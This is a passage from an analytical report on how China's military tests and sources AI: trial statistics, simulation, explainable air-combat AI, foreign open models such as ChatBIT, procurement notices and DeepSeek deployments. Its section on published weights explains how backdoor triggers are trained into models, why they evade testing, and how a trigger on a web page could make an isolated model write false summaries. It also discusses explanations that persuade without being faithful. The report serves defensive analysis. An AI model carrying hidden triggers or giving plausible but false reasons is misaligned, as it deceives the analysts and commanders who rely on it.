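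### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers try a recogniser *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that the recogniser fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 4,700 trials in all. At 20 trials a day, even 3,000 trials take 150 days.

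The trials also have to be independent. A drone might take 3,000 pictures on 30 flights, with the same weather, ground and vehicle throughout each flight. If the pictures from each flight tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Even independent trials may not represent wartime conditions. If a recogniser fails in one of 1,000 typical situations, an enemy who discovers that situation can recreate it every day. The failure rate in war could then be far higher than in the tests, even if the statistics were calculated correctly.

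A common formula for rating weapons has the same difficulty. Yang, He and colleagues describe the ADC method, which calculates effectiveness from a weapon's availability, dependability and capability. The full version uses matrices to cover many possible states of the equipment. For a system that either works or doesn't, it reduces to:

*E* = *A* × *D* × *C*

If a drone is ready for take-off 90% of the time (*A*), keeps working through 95% of its missions (*D*) and then finds its target 80% of the time (*C*), its effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.68. If the enemy introduces a decoy that halves *C*, effectiveness drops to 0.34, although the drone is as ready and dependable as before. An army can measure *A* and *D* by using its equipment in peacetime, but *C* depends on enemy tricks it may not have seen yet.

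### Updates and combinations

Chen Yiling and colleagues explain that software needs different maintenance from hardware because hardware wears out and software does not. Repairing hardware at best restores it to its earlier condition, but each repair to software makes it more reliable unless the repair introduces a new fault.

That condition is difficult to meet with a neural network. An engineer can correct an ordinary program by changing a few lines, but retraining a network can alter the numbers behind all its decisions. *人工智能韧性研究现状及展望*, a review of AI resilience by Li Mohan, Xu Yixiao and colleagues (2026), mentions "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. A recogniser retrained to identify the latest decoy might get worse at telling a bus from an armoured vehicle. *面向机器学习模型安全的测试与修复*, a civilian survey of testing methods by Zhang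 Xiaoyu, Shen Chao and colleagues (2022), adds that a small fluctuation in one artificial neuron can produce a completely different output, and that researchers find it hard to locate such risks in advance.

If every version needed its own 3,000 trials, monthly updates would require 36,000 trials a year. Testers could reuse some earlier results, but only if they knew which behaviours an update had not changed. In wartime, militaries would be under pressure to skip the tests. Chen Yiling and colleagues report that Russia used battlefield data from Ukraine to improve its Lancet-3 attack drone, raising its recognition of armoured vehicles from 65% to 89% by 2025. They present this as an example of how combat experience drives progress. A commander offered such an improvement would not want to wait five months for a test range to confirm it.

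Parts that pass their tests separately can also fail together. Suppose a drone's recognition software and its data link are each allowed to take up to half a second, and both meet that limit. The weapon that receives the target's position passed its own test with a half-second delay, but in the complete system the delay can reach a full second. A lorry travelling at 54 kilometres an hour moves 15 metres in a second, twice as far as the weapon's designers allowed for. Chen Yiling and colleagues describe a larger delay in drone swarms. A single drone's computer can handle only simple flight data, so a distant server has to analyse faults that involve the whole group, which takes seconds when combat requires milliseconds.

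### Simulation and digital twins

Simulation is the obvious way to run thousands of trials cheaply. In *信息化战争条件下的数字化装备试验发展* (2024), Zhong Yue, Zhang Zhuanghe and Wu Jiaji of the PLA's Unit 63966 propose dividing a test into subsystems, building digital models of the terrain and other conditions, and checking the models through repeated modelling, testing and verification. They tried the method on one unnamed piece of equipment and found it quicker, cheaper, more compatible and easier to use than tests with real equipment.

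These are good reasons to run more tests, but they don't show that a simulation finds the same faults as a real trial. A computer could complete 3,000 runs overnight, but the 3/*n* rule would bound the failure rate only inside the simulation. If the modelled terrain has no mud, a recogniser that fails on muddy vehicles will pass every time. The verification cycle is supposed to catch such omissions, so the number of real trials used to check the model matters more than the number of simulated ones.

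Chen Yiling and colleagues favour digital twins, which are virtual copies of particular machines that engineers update with data from the originals. They argue that a twin would let engineers test changes throughout a weapon's life and find software faults that otherwise appear only in combat.

But they concede that most existing digital twins reproduce the hardware. In their example, the twin of a warship's combat system simulates the equipment but cannot show how the fire-control algorithms work or where they fail, which is what an engineer testing AI would most need to know.

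Some of their more encouraging figures also have weak support. They write that generative AI now produces 30% of code and has greatly improved equipment, but they cite a study of manufacturing in Guangdong province. They also claim that digital twins have raised the accuracy of fault prediction to 95%, citing an article on managing the lifetime cost of equipment. Their admissions of shortcomings are more believable, since they would have had little reason to invent problems in a field they want the PLA to invest in.

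Yang, He and colleagues propose bringing battlefield conditions into early performance tests, but only for requirements that depend on those conditions. For example, engineers could measure a drone processor's power use in a laboratory but test its recognition software against jamming and camouflage from the start. This would cost less than making every test realistic and would expose the most likely failures before the design was fixed. Yang, He and colleagues took the idea from the United States, as Chinese test specialists often do. *Research on US Military Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also examines American reforms that respond partly to AI and autonomy.

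### Standard test sets and levels of difficulty

Li Mohan and colleagues, who write about civilian infrastructure such as power grids, make the most detailed proposal for testing AI itself. They divide resilience into four abilities: working normally despite disturbances, resisting attack, recovering from damage and improving afterwards. Research has concentrated on the first two. They complain that most evaluations use metrics such as accuracy or attack success rate, which suit a laboratory but don't measure what happens when several things go wrong at once.

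They recommend shared libraries of realistic scenarios that combine attacks, bad data, broken components and sudden changes in the environment. Tests would progress from a single algorithm to a whole system and from one fault to several. They also want the tests to include attackers who adapt to the defence, because researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had worked against fixed attacks.

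A military version might test a recogniser first on clear images, then on camouflaged vehicles, then on camouflaged vehicles seen through a failing data link while the opponent changed tactics. These levels would measure how difficult the situation is. The PLA would need a separate scale for autonomy, because more errors are acceptable in a drone that only suggests targets to an operator than in one that selects and attacks them by itself.

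Li Mohan and colleagues also want evaluators to record the drawbacks of protecting a model against attack. Some methods of robust training take more than ten times as much computing as ordinary training, and they usually make the model worse at its normal task. An evaluation that measured only resistance to attack would give a high score to a recogniser that was hard to fool, even if it was too slow for a missile or missed more ordinary targets.

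The call for open, reproducible tests suits civilian use better than military use. A shared test set lets a buyer compare suppliers fairly, but suppliers soon learn to do well on it, as researchers did on MSTAR. An enemy who obtained it would also learn which tricks the PLA had prepared for. The PLA could publish practice examples and keep the final test secret, but outsiders could not then check the results.

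### An air-combat program that explains itself

Testers could judge a system from fewer trials if they understood how it reached its decisions. If they knew that a recogniser relied on the grass in its images, they would not need 3,000 flights to reject it. Explanations could also help a pilot decide during a fight whether to follow a machine's advice.

In 2024, Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *Breaking the black box* that scientists in Xi'an had made progress on explainable AI for air combat. According to Chen, their system can explain to people why it makes its decisions during intense battles. Chen presents pilots as the main beneficiaries, because they may soon have to trust AI with their lives.

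Chen concludes that China has overcome the black-box problem, which had baffled militaries for years. However, the same article describes the researchers as still developing the system, which suggests a more modest achievement. China was also testing air-combat AI in flight with drones, some controlled by humans and others by AI, while American test pilots had already flown with the US equivalent.

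Whether the hurdle has gone depends on whether an explanation only has to convince the pilot or also has to give the real cause of the decision. An explanation that convinces the pilot without giving the real cause is plausible but not faithful. People can give a sensible reason for an action that played no part in it, and a program that produces explanations can do the same. Such an explanation is worse than none, because it persuades the pilot to trust a decision that the machine made for some other reason.

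Li Mohan and colleagues describe several ways to obtain explanations. Some methods combine a neural network with logical rules, so that people can verify the reasoning. Others leave the network unchanged and estimate afterwards what influenced it. One of these, SHAP, divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Suppose an air-combat program scores "turn away" at 0.2 when it is given neither the enemy's distance nor speed, 0.6 with distance alone, 0.3 with speed alone and 0.9 with both. Distance adds 0.4 if the program receives it first and 0.6 if it receives it second, so SHAP credits distance with the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives speed 0.2, and together they account for the full increase of 0.7.

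Those numbers could help a developer, but a pilot with two seconds to react needs something like "turning away, enemy too close". This leaves out the speed, which also contributed. Every explanation for a pilot requires choosing what to leave out, and someone has to check that the part that mattered is still there.

Engineers can test whether a program's explanation is faithful by changing the stated reason and running the situation again. If the explanation for breaking off an attack is low fuel, they can replay the fight with full tanks. If the program still breaks off, low fuel was probably not the reason, although one replay does not prove this because another factor may also have been sufficient on its own. Many replays give stronger evidence. If removing the stated reason changed the manoeuvre in 60 of 100 fights, and removing a randomly chosen factor changed it in 55, the explanations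 would be hardly better than guesses.

Counting victories cannot replace this test. If engineers read a program's explanations, noticed a bad habit and retrained the program so that it won more simulated fights, they would have shown that the explanations were useful for development. But a program can win more often while giving false reasons. Pilots saying they trust the program more is even weaker evidence, because a confident falsehood could also increase their trust. Li Mohan and colleagues want evaluators to examine chains of logic and cause and effect as part of their tests of robustness and defence. For an air-combat program, that would mean scoring the explanations separately from the fights.

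## Warnings about foreign frameworks and open models

A weapon can pass all its tests and still contain software that the PLA has no good reason to trust. Chinese developers often start from foreign code, models and data, and run the result on foreign chips. Chinese writers who worry about this fear that a foreign supplier could hide something harmful in a product or stop supplying it to China. A precaution against one danger may not protect against the other. For example, an engineer who stores a copy of a foreign program can keep using it after an embargo, but the copy will still contain any backdoor its maker put there.

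### Four kinds of dependence

A framework is a library of ready-made code for building and training neural networks. Facebook, now Meta, created PyTorch, and Google created TensorFlow. Many developers fine-tune a pretrained network, adapting it with their own data, instead of training one from scratch. They also depend on whoever supplies their data and chips.

| Dependence | What a supplier could do | How well a user could detect tampering |
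|---|---|---|
| Framework | Stop providing updates, leave a flaw unrepaired or hide a backdoor in the code | Fairly well, because engineers can read the code, though there is a great deal of it |
| Pretrained model | Close access to a model on its own computers, or plant a backdoor in one that users download | Poorly, because ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger |
| Training data | Withdraw a dataset, or put false examples and labels into it | Partly, because people can check samples but may miss a few false examples among millions |
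| Chips | Refuse to sell them, or hide a circuit that leaks data or shuts the chip down | Very poorly without the chip's design and a specialised laboratory |

The civilian Chinese report *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI security framework", 2020) covers the first three. It warns that developers of open-source frameworks and libraries of pretrained models could sabotage them or write bad code. Its example is 24 security flaws in TensorFlow that the Chinese company 360 disclosed in September 2020. Those flaws are not evidence of sabotage, and 360 could look for them because Google publishes the code.

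The report also warns of poisoned data, both in open datasets and at companies that collect, clean and label data for others. Some of those companies are Chinese, so the danger is partly domestic. In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also warned the public about poisoned training data.

A flaw in foreign data can last a long time, as the telltale backgrounds in the American MSTAR images did. That flaw was accidental, but the usual test scores never revealed it, and they would not have revealed a deliberate flaw of the same kind.

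Chinese officials have voiced both fears about chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. The United States had also restricted exports of these chips.

### Why published weights can hide a backdoor

Meta and several Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their language models, so anyone can download and run them. People often call these models "open source", but outsiders can't inspect them the way an engineer can search a program's code for a line that sends data abroad. A model with 13 billion weights is a list of numbers, and none of them on its own encodes an instruction such as "lie when this phrase appears".

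An attacker who trains a backdoored model pursues two goals at once. Let *w* stand for the weights of the model *f*, *t* for the trigger and *y*′ for the wrong answer the attacker wants:

choose *w* to minimise the average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *L*(*f*(*x* + *t*), *y*′)

The first term rewards correct answers to ordinary inputs, and the second rewards the wrong answer whenever the trigger *t* is present. Testers who don't know *t* can measure only the first term, so a backdoored model may score as well as a clean one.

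Finding the trigger by guessing is impractical. If a model's vocabulary has 32,000 words and word fragments, and the trigger is a particular sequence of three, there are 32,000³, or about 33 trillion, possible triggers. A computer that tested 1,000 a second would need more than a thousand years to try them all. Researchers have faster methods, such as working backwards from a suspicious output, but these help most when the researchers already have some idea of what the attacker wants.

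Verma and Patel point out in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that such triggers also escape code review and inventories of software components. They write for Trend Micro, which sells security products and so benefits from alarm, but the mathematics supports this claim.

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor either. According to *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, the maker of an open model can plant a backdoor before release and later use it to extract the private data that someone else fine-tuned the model on. The maker only needs to be able to query the fine-tuned model. For a military user, that data could be intelligence reports.

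An army can block this theft by keeping the model on an isolated network. Isolation helps less against a trigger hidden in the text the model normally processes. If the PLA uses a model to summarise foreign news, an adversary could publish the trigger phrase on a website and wait for an analyst to copy the page onto the isolated network. The model couldn't send secrets out, but it could still write a false summary.

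### What military and police authors warn about

*Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) discusses models rather than frameworks. All five researchers work at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police in Xi'an. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force that answers to the Central Military Commission but is separate from the PLA.

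They note that developers usually train the underlying models on public civilian data, which leaves doubts about the data and the values the models express. They argue that casually building in a model that is not demonstrably secure and controllable could leak secrets and mislead commanders. They recommend models that can run offline on a physically separate network, military texts with traceable origins, and regular checks of what the models write.

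Gao and colleagues favour customising open civilian models, provided the user controls the result, and don't ask the armed forces to avoid foreign ones. Military data is already kept on separate networks to prevent leaks, and they admit that this worsens the shortage of training data by making the data hard to label and share.

Tang Shanhong and colleagues at the AMS's Military Science Information Research Center had raised related concerns a year earlier, in a November 2023 article summarised by Haver (2025) in *Artificial Eyes*. They listed "data leakage, algorithmic black boxes, value bias, and unexplainability" among the reliability problems of generative AI, and said it was difficult to train models on state secrets.

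Tang and colleagues also feared that rival countries would use generative AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. This requires no access to the supplier or the training data, because the analysts collect the forgeries themselves. Haver cites similar warnings in two other military texts. Yang Baosheng warned in PLA Daily in June 2020, well before ChatGPT, that intelligence agencies could use deepfakes against their rivals. In September 2024, Yuan Weilin and colleagues at NUDT wrote that deepfakes make it much harder to exploit the mass of information online.

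The AMS group proposed introducing generative AI gradually, evaluating its effect and developing ways to trace and verify its output. Other parts of the defence industry see the technology as an opportunity. In April 2024, the arms manufacturer NORINCO's Ordnance Science and Research Academy applied for a patent on using OpenAI's video generator Sora to influence an adversary's decisions.

Police academics have a different complaint about foreign models. In June 2024, Zhang Guoqing and colleagues at the People's Public Security University warned that ChatGPT, an American product trained largely on English texts, could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. A supplier could cause this unintentionally by training a model on its own society's writing.

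Defence researchers also take part in civilian work on these risks. A researcher at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, co-wrote *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

### The fear of being cut off

Concern about losing access to foreign frameworks predates concern about language models. Hu and Soo's *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions* describes a Shanghai start-up that, like many companies, chose TensorFlow and PyTorch. Some people in the industry wanted a popular Chinese framework as insurance against a "doomsday scenario". In February 2022, CAICT's *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)* discussed two Chinese frameworks in detail, Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore.

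Defence experts had the same concern about hardware. Bresnick found a few articles that urged China to develop its own semiconductors, although almost all the articles he read predate the American chip controls of October 2022. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance reported that companies expected obtaining the most advanced sensor technology from developed countries to be "impossible".

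The damage from a cut-off would depend on the product. Google and Meta can't take back code or weights that Chinese engineers have already downloaded, so an embargo would mainly deny them later improvements. But a supplier can immediately cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers. In June 2024 the AMS War Research Institute applied for a patent on a way to turn internet reports into data for strategic analysis, and discussed fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface. The following month OpenAI began blocking access to its interface from China.

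The PLA's existing chips would keep working after an embargo, but it would need more chips and newer ones. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Beijing identified advanced semiconductors as a vulnerability more than a decade ago and now tries to keep buying American chips while building up its own industry. Its fear of an embargo is reasonable, since McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) used the PLA's own procurement documents as evidence for restricting chip sales to China.

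### ChatBIT and Meta's reply

The best-known case of PLA researchers using a foreign model is ChatBIT, which Zhang and colleagues described in June 2024. They fine-tuned Meta's model on public military dialogues they had collected online.

Pomfret and Pang (2024) brought ChatBIT to wide attention with their Reuters article, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They identify the base model as Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023. However, Meta released the original LLaMA that month, not Llama 2, and Zhang and colleagues call the base model LLaMA-13B, so ChatBIT was probably based on the older model.

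Zhang and colleagues claimed that ChatBIT gave more accurate and reliable answers about military subjects. They also hoped to extend it from intelligence analysis to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. But it beat Vicuna-13B by only 1.6 to 3.2 points on the word-overlap measures. Vicuna is also a fine-tuned version of Meta's model, so the test compared two adaptations of the same American product.

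Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, cites an example from the paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the lab's work correctly and Vicuna did not. A single correct answer is weak evidence of how often ChatBIT was wrong.

Pomfret and Pang also reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung's account shows that the 90% figure describes Vicuna, though a hurried reader could take it as ChatBIT's score. Even for Vicuna the figure is doubtful, because its developers had claimed 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, an earlier and weaker product than GPT-4, and had used GPT-4 as the judge.

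Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Its terms ban military use, but it can do little to enforce the ban once the weights are public. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 training dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) on which developers train most models. Her doubts about the results were reasonable, but the comparison is uneven because ChatBIT inherited what Meta's model had learned from about a trillion tokens, and its developers needed the dialogues only to adapt that model.

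Americans mostly argued about whether Meta had helped the PLA. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) questioned in its title whether the PLA's use of the model mattered. For a Chinese security officer, it is more awkward that AMS researchers proposed supporting commanders with an American company's model. Neither the abstract nor the press accounts mention checking that model for backdoors.

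There were other such projects besides ChatBIT. Cheung describes researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China who used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made quick adjustments. In a simulation, the combination raised the jamming program's reward score by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at a NORINCO institute explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

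### Foreign and Chinese models in patents

Haver's report gives the broadest view of what PLA-linked organisations use. She works for Insikt Group, the research division of Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about security threats and so has some interest in finding them. But anyone can look up the patent applications she cites. The table summarises five of them.

| Applicant and date | Purpose | Models named |
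|---|---|---|
| AMS War Research Institute, June 2024 | Turn internet reports of events into data for strategic analysis | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| AMS Systems Engineering Institute, September 2024 | Summarise open-source intelligence | Foreign: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Claude, Gopher, Chinchilla, Sparrow. Chinese: ChatGLM, ERNIE, Qwen-VL |
| NUDT, October 2024 | Process satellite images | Llama 2 and Code Llama |
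| Ordnance Science and Research Academy, October 2024 | Support every stage of intelligence work | ChatGLM |
| AMS Military Science Information Research Center, December 2024 | Write Chinese news briefs from English websites | Foreign: Llama, BLOOM. Chinese: ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan |

An applicant that names a model has not necessarily used it. Google DeepMind never released Gopher, Chinchilla or Sparrow to the public, so the Systems Engineering Institute probably listed them as background. The NUDT application is better evidence of use, because it repeatedly refers to specific versions of Llama that anyone could download.

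Haver's procurement evidence is harder to check because Insikt Group holds the documents privately. She identifies three likely purchases or attempted purchases of generative AI for intelligence work and 15 less certain ones. In one of the three, a research institute of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation asked for a tool "based on an OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology. But many developers, including Chinese ones, copy the format of OpenAI's interface so that customers can switch models easily, so the institute may only have wanted compatibility with that format.

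Tianji, a "military large model" from the Chinese defence contractor DataExa, appears in both Haver's report and the military literature. It is designed for tasks such as intelligence analysis and planning. Haver uses a company press release to trace its components to ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM. Gao and colleagues name the same three models and say that Tianji is essentially still an application platform with these models built in. They may have relied on the same press release, and they had a reason to be unflattering because their own laboratory developed a competing system. But they describe Tianji's foreign components without objecting to them, even though the same article warns against models the user can't control.

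Chinese models have since become more prominent. DataExa's patent application of September 2024 uses Alibaba's Qwen, and by early 2025 procurement documents mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek more often than ChatGLM or Qwen. Geng Guotong, one of the ChatBIT researchers, is also the first-named inventor on the December 2024 application, which lists three Chinese models and two foreign ones. The warnings may not have caused this shift. Qwen and DeepSeek were much better than the first LLaMA by then, especially in Chinese, so engineers with no security concerns would probably have made the same choice.

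### Whether Chinese replacements are safer

A Chinese supplier is much less likely than a foreign one to cut off the PLA. Chinese authorities can also question its staff, punish it for sabotage and demand its training records, which they could never require Meta to hand over. With those records, investigators could look for poisoned examples in the data instead of searching for a trigger among billions of weights.

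The PLA would still have to trust the supplier's employees, its data and its protection against intruders. A dishonest engineer in Hangzhou could plant a backdoor as easily as one in California, and it would be just as hard to find in the weights. Chinese developers also collect much of the same public text as foreign ones, so a poisoned web page could end up in the training data of both. Haver mentions allegations that DeepSeek trained its models partly on the output of OpenAI's. If so, an American model's mistakes could have passed into a Chinese one without any American supplier.

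Domestic models may also be biased. Haver argues that developers who want to sell to the PLA will make their models conform to Communist Party ideology. Analysts could then receive answers that confirm what the leadership already believes, including its worst assumptions about foreign countries. The police academics who feared "Western capitalist values" would consider such a model safer, but it could mislead a commander who needs an accurate estimate of an enemy's intentions.

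Chinese frameworks have ordinary bugs too. *Designing Deep Learning Frameworks for LLMs* classifies the bugs that affect large models, using problem reports from users of MindSpore as well as PyTorch and TensorFlow. A framework with fewer users worldwide also has fewer people looking for its flaws. A Chinese framework that runs on American chips replaces foreign software but still depends on foreign hardware.

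Americans now have the same problem with Chinese models. An American company that downloads Qwen cannot interpret its weights any better than the AMS could interpret LLaMA's. In *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) reports that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025.

A cautious user on either side could give the same document to two models from unrelated suppliers and investigate when their answers differ. A trigger planted in one model would probably not work in the other. This check would not catch errors that both models had learned from the same public data, and it would double the computing power needed, a serious drawback for a military short of advanced chips.

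## What procurement notices and reported deployments show

Procurement notices can show which kinds of trustworthiness the PLA asks suppliers for. A unit that publishes a notice has to say what it wants delivered and usually expects to pay for it, while an officer can complain about untrustworthy AI in a journal without the PLA changing anything it buys. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco and colleagues at CSET examined more than 9,000 notices.

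### How CSET selected the notices

The notices date from January 2023 to December 2024. Almost all are procurement announcements, disclosures of procurement intent, requests for quotations or open tenders. The researchers used keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to select them from a larger set of PLA documents. The model also translated each notice and extracted project details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves. For this study they focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and checked the translations of those notices against the original Chinese.

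Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes hardware that may enable AI, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. It excludes medical systems, so the set can't show what PLA hospitals buy. Some of the notices may not involve AI. For example, several space-related notices are for an "algorithm", which could mean ordinary orbital mechanics. The word 目标 is also ambiguous, since it can mean a target to attack or an object for a program to detect.

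Probasco and colleagues don't count the notices by technique or task, because many are vague and others cover several tasks at once. Their study can therefore show that a requirement exists, but not how common it is. They also don't cite individual notices, which are sensitive and no longer online.

### Small budgets and short deadlines

The PLA wanted software to find submarines in sonar data, combine satellite images with radar and video, and predict social unrest from news and social media. In one notice, it requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting notices covered finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few covered assessing damage after a strike. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

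Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is probably trying out prototypes and has low expectations of each one. The deadlines leave little time for testing. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 could take 150 days of trials, which is longer than a three-month contract and most of the length of a six-month one.

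Many notices also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. This is a weak check on the supplier, since an established company can sell bad software.

### Requirements that bear on trust

The study describes some procurement notices with requests for protection against deception, but none with requests for explainability or resistance to adversarial examples.

The most detailed notice is for software to detect deepfakes, which are images, video or audio that AI has forged or altered. The software had to recognise when someone had replaced a face or a whole head in images or video. The supplier had to deliver four detection models and three benchmark datasets to test them. Using several models helps because a detector trained to spot one forgery method often misses another, but it can also increase false alarms. Suppose each model misses 20% of forgeries and wrongly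 flags 5% of genuine pictures. If their errors were independent and one alarm were enough to flag a picture, the four together would miss only 0.16% of forgeries (0.2⁴) but flag about 18.5% of genuine pictures (1 − 0.95⁴).

Probasco and colleagues list the functions and quantities in that notice but mention no minimum detection rate. The same order covers both the models and the benchmarks, so if one company supplies both, it can choose test forgeries that its own models handle well.

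Some notices for face recognition set stricter requirements, asking for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million that can also identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with "up to 97 percent accuracy". "Up to" sets no minimum, so the original probably asked for a system that reaches 97%. To confirm the rate of one in 10 million with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30 million captures without an error. A camera taking 25 pictures a second could produce that many in two weeks, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so they would be much weaker evidence than 30 million independent captures.

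Another notice specifies "anti-spoofing features", and one specifies "liveness" detection, which checks that the camera is looking at a living person instead of a photograph or a mask. This is the clearest requirement in the study for AI that withstands deliberate deception. But the units may not have thought much about adversarial attacks, because companies commonly sell such checks with their face-recognition products. The researchers found the requirements for base security systems "strikingly similar to one another", so units may have copied them from a template or a manufacturer's brochure.

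The PLA also asks for robustness without using the word. One notice is for better recognition of camouflaged personnel, others are for helping missiles separate targets from background clutter, and others are for algorithms that counteract enemy jamming. A search for 鲁棒性 (robustness) could miss all of these. A search for "backdoor" could return irrelevant results, since the PLA's request for AI tools to detect cyber backdoors probably concerns intruders in its networks rather than hidden behaviour in a model.

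Notices about data partly support the complaints in Chinese journals. The PLA asked for large datasets on ocean noise, temperature, salinity and shipping, and for software to label video and audio automatically. It also wanted to analyse radio signals with weak supervision, a way of training on rough or incomplete labels, which suggests that good labels were scarce. The study mentions no purchase of labelled images of foreign tanks or launchers, but an ordinary commercial supplier would struggle to provide those. The same three researchers discuss the PLA's wider programme in CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article for *Foreign Affairs*. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they say the PLA lacks many of the datasets it needs, including classified images of military platforms and the electromagnetic signatures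 of radars and weapons.

### Why the notices may omit explainability

Secrecy probably doesn't explain the lack of published requests for explainable software, since the PLA openly asked for tools to interfere with satellite communications and to make deepfakes. Secrecy better explains why test conditions are missing, because publishing them would show an enemy which tricks the PLA had prepared for.

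A more ordinary reason is that acceptance criteria can appear instead in the contract or in general standards such as GJB 3677B. The PLA may also postpone demanding requirements until a prototype has shown some promise. Explainability is also hard to specify. A purchasing officer can require 97% accuracy, but would need an agreed test to decide whether a program's explanations were good enough.

The gap may also come from how the study was done. Probasco and colleagues focused on what the PLA wants AI to do, and they describe only some of the notices. Strict requirements are most likely in orders for major weapons, which are missing from the set. Searching all 9,000 notices for 可解释 (explainable) and 对抗样本 (adversarial example) would be a quick way to check, although few people outside CSET could do it now that the originals are offline. Until someone does that, the omission is only weak evidence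 that the PLA doesn't care.

### DeepSeek's first year in the military

The clearest reports of use concern DeepSeek, whose R1 model became famous in January 2025. CSET's set includes requests for DeepSeek models from before that date. *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), from the Washington research institute FDD, summarises a South China Morning Post article of 23 March. According to the summary, the PLA's Central Theatre Command said military hospitals had used DeepSeek to provide treatment plans for doctors. The summary also says the National Defence Mobilisation Office in Nanjing had issued a manual on using DeepSeek to plan emergency evacuations.

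Contractors had already begun to advertise their use of DeepSeek. In February the state arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a combat-support vehicle that drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, a Reuters investigation (Baptista and Potkin, 2025), reports that the vehicle was "powered by DeepSeek". Large language models are usually too slow to steer a vehicle at that speed, so DeepSeek may only interpret orders or plan routes. Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions.

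The table grades these and other reports by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Reported use | Where the claim comes from | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment plans in PLA hospitals | Central Theatre Command, through the press | Official statement of use |
| Evacuation planning in Nanjing | A mobilisation office's manual | Official guidance, with no evidence that anyone has followed it in an emergency |
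| Research at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute | A senior engineer there | User's statement, about design work |
| Norinco P60 vehicle | Officials' press statements at its launch | Vendor's claim |
| Assessing 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds | Researchers at Xi'an Technological University | Developer's claim that Reuters could not verify |
| AI tools and hardware from private companies | PLA procurement site | Contract awards |
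| Control of unmanned vehicles | A PLA notice | Request only |
| Commanding operations | FDD's reading of Chinese state media | Inference |

FDD says state media indicated that senior commanders "may be planning" to command operations with DeepSeek. But the newspaper it quotes, *Guangming Daily*, says only that DeepSeek plays a growing role in military intelligentization.

The Xi'an claim looks doubtful on arithmetic alone. Reuters reports that the same task would supposedly take human planners 48 hours, or about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time for a team to assess a battle. At the claimed 48 seconds, the machine would have spent 4.8 milliseconds on each scenario. A large language model usually needs longer than that to produce a single word, so unless many computers shared the work, a conventional simulation probably did most of the computing. The figures also don't show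 whether the assessments were right.

Even the official statements need some caution. According to FDD, the Communist Party had earlier tried to censor reports that the PLA was using Baidu's Ernie model in non-combat roles, but it promoted DeepSeek. The burst of reports in early 2025 may therefore partly reflect what the Party allowed people to publicise.

### Tenders and contracts

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of documents, posted on the PLA's procurement site over six months, that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau concede that this is a small number for a site that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters' count is not fully independent, because the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau's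 institution, gave it their findings before publication. Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind those findings.

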